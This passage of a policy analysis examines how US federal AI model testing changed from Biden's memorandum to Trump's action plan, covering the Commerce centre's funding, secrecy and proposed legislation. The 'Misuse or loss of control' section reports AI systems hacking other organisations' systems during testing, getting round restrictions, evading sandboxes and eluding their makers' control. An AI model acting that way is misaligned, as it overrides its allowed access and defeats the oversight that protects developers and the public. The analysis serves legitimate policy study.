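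A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to manage the centre when he told it to stop publishing.

On 8 November the Associated Press cited two anonymous former government officials as saying that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could have been a first step in the October plan or a substitute for it. Less than two weeks later, the arrangement lost Cairncross, one of its two intended supervisors. DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*, reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer would replace him. In October, Trump had also given Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the job of coordinating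 AI policy, so it is unclear who will supervise the centre's staff.

Supporters of the move argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Anthropic's models in June is good evidence for the claim about prominence. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but the results had little influence on the decision. None of the seven officials whom Politico named as taking part in the discussions worked at the centre, and those making the decision did not have to use its results. A week later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Lutnick was negotiating over access to advanced models at the G7 summit while Fall held technical meetings in Washington.

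Britain offers a precedent for having AI testers work closely with government leaders. Jade Leung is both chief technology officer of the British institute and the prime minister's AI adviser. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than the American centre does.

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that politics could affect judgements on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. The Brennan Center complains more broadly that the administration had already gutted and politicised the agencies it now expects to handle testing.

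No example of an altered finding seems to be public. The British institute publishes enough for other researchers to spot a result that looks too favourable, which makes Leung's closeness to the prime minister easier to accept. The American centre would have a similar closeness without comparable publications, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing an altered finding. An informal reporting line also leaves fewer documents for Congress to request later.

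The developers' own publications are a partial check on the centre's work. Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The centre may have found less, or it may have shared its findings in confidence, as its agreements provide, and the companies kept them confidential.

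### The bill to put the centre into law

The centre exists only because a commerce secretary set it up, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make it permanent. MeriTalk reports that his proposal follows a recommendation from a bipartisan AI task force he helped lead in the previous Congress. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, dates from 18 June 2026, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. It would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

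The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provides now, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer explains that a House rule prevented the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriators. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, although the plan aims to recruit more of them.

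A statute would protect the centre from the kind of change that ended the memorandum, because a president can't repeal an act of Congress. It would do less to protect the centre's capacity. A law that only established the centre and listed its duties would not have kept Burns in his job, and officials could still have told the centre to stop publishing unless Congress had forbidden them to. The law also would not oblige anyone to act on the results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected the centre to keep doing much the same work under the bill, "maybe a little bit better".

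The bill calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because Commerce's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with finding fault in American products. Obernolte has also drafted a much larger AI bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan that would authorise the full $100 million, but a dispute over whether it should override state AI laws has delayed it.

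The committee's approval on 25 June is the latest action listed in AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

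## Competing judgements of how much survived

People who have followed the testing programme mostly agree on what happened but disagree about how much it changed. Some see continuity, because the renamed Commerce Department centre kept testing models for much the same dangers. Others think the programme narrowed to weapons and hacking and became less accountable to the public. Trump's own officials and some of their critics claim that he broke with Biden altogether.

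### Continuity

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name". Carson was judging by the duties Lutnick had just announced, which overlapped heavily with Biden's. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), published five days before the announcement, gives him some further support. It reported that a draft gave the institute largely the same responsibilities and that the name under consideration still included "safety", so officials had evidently more or less settled the duties before the name.

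The plan seemed to confirm this view. Whitford found continuity in its approach to testing, even though Trump had introduced the plan as a sharp contrast with a "woke" predecessor and his "crazy rules". In a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Carson described the plan as "increasing oversight of AI systems" while avoiding firm regulation. In "AI Safety By Another Name?", Steptoe's lawyers pointed to a line suggesting that regulators should in time explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, which could let voluntary tests affect what a company is allowed to do.

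The argument became stronger in 2026, when the centre signed agreements with more companies and gained the option of classified testing. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was testing frontier models as it had since Biden's time.

Carson had an interest in making these claims, since a group that wants a programme to survive will naturally present it to a new administration as the administration's own. His organisation traced NIST's evaluation of frontier AI to Trump's first term, which is a stretch because the institute that does this work was founded in 2023. But he also warned that Congress still had to provide enough money and authority. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) thought guarding against these risks should be a bipartisan priority, but similarly expected the plan's value to depend on how agencies carried it out.

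A dated list of the centre's 40-odd evaluations would be the best evidence on whether Carson was right. The case for continuity would be very strong if most of them covered unreleased American models and the evaluations continued after June 2026, but much weaker if most covered Chinese models that anyone can download.

### Narrowing

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) give the fullest early statement of the opposing case in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*. They accept that security risks are well documented and measurable, but call an approach built on them "potentially narrow". In their view, "safety" had implied a commitment to reduce harm in general, including long-term and catastrophic harm. They feared that the government was "accelerating past accountability".

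They wrote three weeks before the plan came out, and the plan's recommendations on interpretability and control address part of their complaint. But most later events support their view. The Commerce centre's instructions no longer mention autonomy, its misuse guidance is still a draft, nobody has to send the president a yearly report, and officials have halted most public reports on models.

Their evidence about public opinion is weaker. They classified the 10,068 comments that the White House received while preparing the plan, and found that close to 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. But the commenters chose to take part, so this doesn't show what the public wants. Of the submissions from the largest technology companies, 41% supported what the authors call accelerationism, so most did not, even by the authors' own classification.

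A better objection is that the programme was never very broad in practice. Even under Biden, neither of the two published exercises tested for loss of control. Much of the narrowing is therefore in work the centre was supposed to do later. That is still a loss, because an official who wants to start such work now has less to cite in support of it.

If the Commerce centre published one test for loss of control, or resumed regular reports on American models, that would weaken the narrowing case more than several new agreements with companies would.

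### A break, according to both sides

The Trump administration says that Biden burdened AI with rules and Trump removed them. That is true of Executive Order 14110, which required some developers to report to the government, but it is hard to apply to the memorandum's testing section, which placed no obligations on developers. To support the claim there, officials would need to name a model release that the section stopped or delayed, and there is no obvious candidate.

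Critics describe the same break as a loss. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy-rights group EPIC objects that Trump replaced the memorandum without replacing its companion framework. That framework banned certain government uses of AI, required extra scrutiny of high-impact uses and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC also points out that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

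EPIC's complaint is serious and probably the best-founded claim of a break with the 2024 memorandum. But it concerns how the military and intelligence agencies may use AI, so it could be entirely right even if weapons-related testing of models continued unchanged. The joint risk-management strategy that NSPM-11 required by October 2026 could answer much of EPIC's criticism if officials published it and it banned particular uses, but it would still barely address how models are tested for misuse.

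Some observers claimed a break in the testing itself. In February 2025, after reports of planned layoffs at NIST, Meyer wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for". That was a reasonable reading of the news at the time, but it turned out to be wrong.

By May 2026 commentators were describing the administration's renewed interest in AI oversight as a reversal. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, calling it "a 180". Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had just compared the process he wanted for new models to drug approval. Such compulsory approval would have gone far beyond anything in Biden's memorandum, and the order Trump signed the following month ruled it out.

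The White House changed its mind about how much the testing mattered, but this was not a complete reversal, because the Commerce Department's centre had not stopped testing.

### Text or capacity

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Comparing the documents shows that most of the named agencies, deadlines and reports have gone, while comparing the organisations shows a centre with more company agreements than before, the same basic budget and no permanent director.

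Dean Ball, the plan's main author, offered some support to both sides in an interview with Statecraft, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He called the plan a "should" document with no "shalls", and said that the executive order provisions agencies carry out are the ones with deadlines. By that standard the memorandum was the stronger document, but its record is mixed. The centre probably tested the required two models well before the deadline, but the guidance for developers, which had the same deadline, never got past a draft.

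Ball also noticed agencies citing the plan to justify related work that it didn't directly call for. If that is common, a clause-by-clause comparison understates the plan's influence. He left the government soon after the plan was published and was talking about his own work, so his account of its good reception deserves some skepticism.

The most detailed estimate of capacity comes from IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It priced the tasks that the plan and Lutnick gave the Commerce centre:

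| Version of the centre | Yearly cost or funding |
|---|---|
| Able to carry out all its tasks | $84 million |
| Able to run basic evaluations and set baseline standards | $26 million |
| Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| Funding in fiscal 2026, including the loan | About $15 million |

The centre therefore has less than a fifth of what IFP thinks the full job requires, and too little even for the limited version. Trump's request would be just enough for the limited version if Congress approved it. IFP also reports that CISA, which protects critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, which limits how much the centre's expertise can help.

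In November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers reached a similar view in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. They call the plan a "solid blueprint" that lacks legal authority, detailed rules and money. They expect voluntary cooperation to fall short as companies come to have more to lose from openness, so they want the White House to have a plan ready for compulsory testing.

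IFP's $84 million figure measures how far the centre is from the plan's goals, and the centre was short of money under Biden too. The figure is therefore good evidence that the programme is inadequate, but not that it shrank. Capacity is a better guide than the texts to whether the government will test next year's models properly, though the texts matter more for working out whom to blame if it doesn't.

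### Misuse or loss of control

If the main danger is a person using a model to build a weapon or break into a network, most of the memorandum's important work has some kind of successor, although there is little evidence of one for biological and nuclear testing. If a model acting against its operators is a comparable danger, officials dropped one of the main tasks.

There was a reasonable case for putting misuse first in 2025, because governments already understood terrorists and hackers, and testers had some idea of what to measure. But the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) responded to the plan by urging the administration to consider artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, and how to keep effective control of it. Egan and colleagues also list loss of control alongside cyberattacks and biological risks.

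Leaving it out has become harder to defend since then. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, cites disclosures in summer 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations' systems during testing. Klare says the administration's approach became more cautious partly because of evidence that models were getting round their restrictions. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for mandatory federal standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). They wanted the tests to cover "sandbox evasion", in which a model gets round the limits of its closed test environment.

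In September, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. So politicians are talking about loss of control again, but the government still has no named public programme to test for it.

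Someone who thinks misuse is the main risk should probably change their mind if a model caused serious damage that no user had asked for. The opposite view would be less plausible if developers could show that such behaviour had become rare, even in models left to work unsupervised for weeks.

### Whether secret testing counts as oversight

Defenders of the current secrecy can fairly point out that Biden also ordered classified tests, and some tests would be useless or dangerous if they weren't secret. But Biden's officials also published detailed reports on new American models, and Trump's officials have released much less about such models, for example the scores included for comparison in reports on Chinese models.

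The dispute is easier to follow if we distinguish two kinds of oversight, the government checking companies and outsiders checking the government. The NSA can do the first in complete secrecy by examining a model, warning the developer and helping decide who gets early access. But nobody outside the agency can tell whether it chose a sensible threshold or applied it fairly. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that when the White House finalised its testing framework in August, it disclosed neither the metrics nor the date when companies would start using it.

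This is why Chowdhury worries that evaluations could become "another political tool". Taylor, a physicist who helped to set up the Commerce centre, wants safety benchmarks to be "public and interpretable". He says AI's new mathematical results came with proofs that others could check, but the tools for checking everything else are poor. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car testing, where the government publishes crash-test results. The comparison is imperfect because AI test results, unlike crash-test reports, could help someone cause harm.

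There are ways to check secret work without publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists wants outside checks on the NSA's assessments, and wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Egan and colleagues propose regular reports to Congress. Some dangerous findings can also be public, such as those from the chatbot tests by Congress's auditors, which FedScoop covered.

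Senator Budd argues for publication on more commercial grounds, because he wants the centre's research to help American AI developers. A Republican can make that argument without accusing anyone of hiding information.

Sceptics of secret testing would be most persuaded if a developer confirmed that a classified finding had made it fix or delay a model. Defenders would have to reconsider if a serious error had gone unnoticed for lack of outside review. Secrecy makes either kind of evidence less likely to become public.

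### The security label

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. An official who wanted to keep testing whether models could help people make bioweapons therefore had good reason to call the work national security. On this view, dropping the word "safety" was a minor loss because the new label protected the programme.

The timing fits, since the institute seemed close to dissolution that month and by June had a new name and most of its old duties. But the May draft kept both the duties and the word "safety", so at least some officials evidently thought the programme could survive without a new name. Biden had also already put the tests in a national security memorandum, so Trump's officials didn't have to invent a national security justification for them.

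One argument is that the national security label did harm by helping officials choose which risks to study and who would see the results. Weapons and hacking are more obviously security matters than bias and privacy. Once officials treat a subject as a national security matter, they can give it to an intelligence agency and classify the results, and in 2026 they did both.

Britain's experience suggests that the label didn't make this inevitable. Its government renamed its own institute from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. In MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, Carson responded that the title could change as long as the work went on. The British institute still publishes findings on named American models. The word "security" can also cover loss of control, since a model that breaks into other people's computers is a security problem by any ordinary definition.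 American officials could have used the label more broadly and openly than they did.

Lutnick's statement shows how flexible the term "national security" is. He complained about regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". In the same announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce kept the cyber, biological and chemical evaluations and said AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. Carvão (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" the next day.

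The contradiction mostly disappears if Lutnick objected to restrictions and not to measurement, because voluntary tests don't limit innovators. But the tests were also voluntary under Biden, and the institute had no power to regulate anyone, so on this reading his complaint didn't apply to the institute he was renaming.

A year later his department forced two Anthropic models offline on national security grounds. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that it was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company, in effect, that its models weren't safe for the public. Nothing in the memorandum's testing section went that far. The national security label, which may have protected a voluntary programme in 2025, was now the basis for a much stronger intervention that made little use of the programme's results.

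### What kept the testing alive

All three judgements tend to assume that the documents mattered. The testing might have continued without either of them, because companies wanted it and the models were becoming more dangerous.

| Activity | Biden's memorandum | Trump's plan | Other support | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing American models at Commerce | Ordered | Recommended | Company agreements from August 2024 | More companies, few public results |
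| Misuse guidance for developers | Ordered, with a deadline | No clear match | Work under way before the memorandum | Unfinished |
| Classified cyber tests | Ordered, with a deadline | General support | Alarm over Mythos | New order and framework |
| Tests of system autonomy | Ordered | Absent | Some lawmakers and researchers | No named public programme |
| Tests of Chinese models | No separate task | Recommended | Competition with China, downloadable models | Several public reports |

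The activities that did best had a powerful supporter outside the documents. A presidential deadline wasn't enough to get the misuse guidance finished. Five examples are too few to separate the causes, but they suggest that a document helps most when someone influential already wants the work done.

The companies were the most consistent supporters. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to turn the institute into a "single, efficient ‘front door’" to the government, according to Carvão and colleagues, who see this as a bid for speed over scrutiny. In June 2026, a week before news of the publication halt, OpenAI called for a stronger centre, according to Gizmodo. A company that deals with one expert federal office may hope to avoid fifty different state laws, which helps explain why voluntary testing lasted but did not lead to compulsory rules. Gary McGraw, who runs a non-profit AI security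 institute, told Goldman he feared that the companies might be policing themselves.

New capabilities explain much of what happened in 2026. Goldman attributes the renewed interest in oversight to concern about Mythos and broader fears of cyberattacks and misuse. Since Mythos would have alarmed any administration, the cyber order is weak evidence of whether Biden's instruction to the NSA had survived until then.

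Some evidence suggests that the documents had effects of their own. The TRAINS taskforce is good evidence that the memorandum helped agencies work together. The renegotiated company agreements that Axios reported in May 2026 suggest that the plan affected the terms of the tests, though they don't show that the companies would otherwise have left.

Even Lutnick's list may not be independent of the plan, though it came out seven weeks earlier. Ball said that the plan was about three-quarters of the way to its final form by late April 2025, and that he then sent nearly all of it to the Commerce Department for review. Lutnick's staff may have borrowed from the draft, or the plan's drafters may have borrowed from them.

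The Commerce centre would probably have kept testing American models without either document, because it already had willing companies and capable staff. The memorandum probably brought other agencies in sooner. The plan may have helped mainly by letting Trump's appointees defend the testing as the president's own policy.
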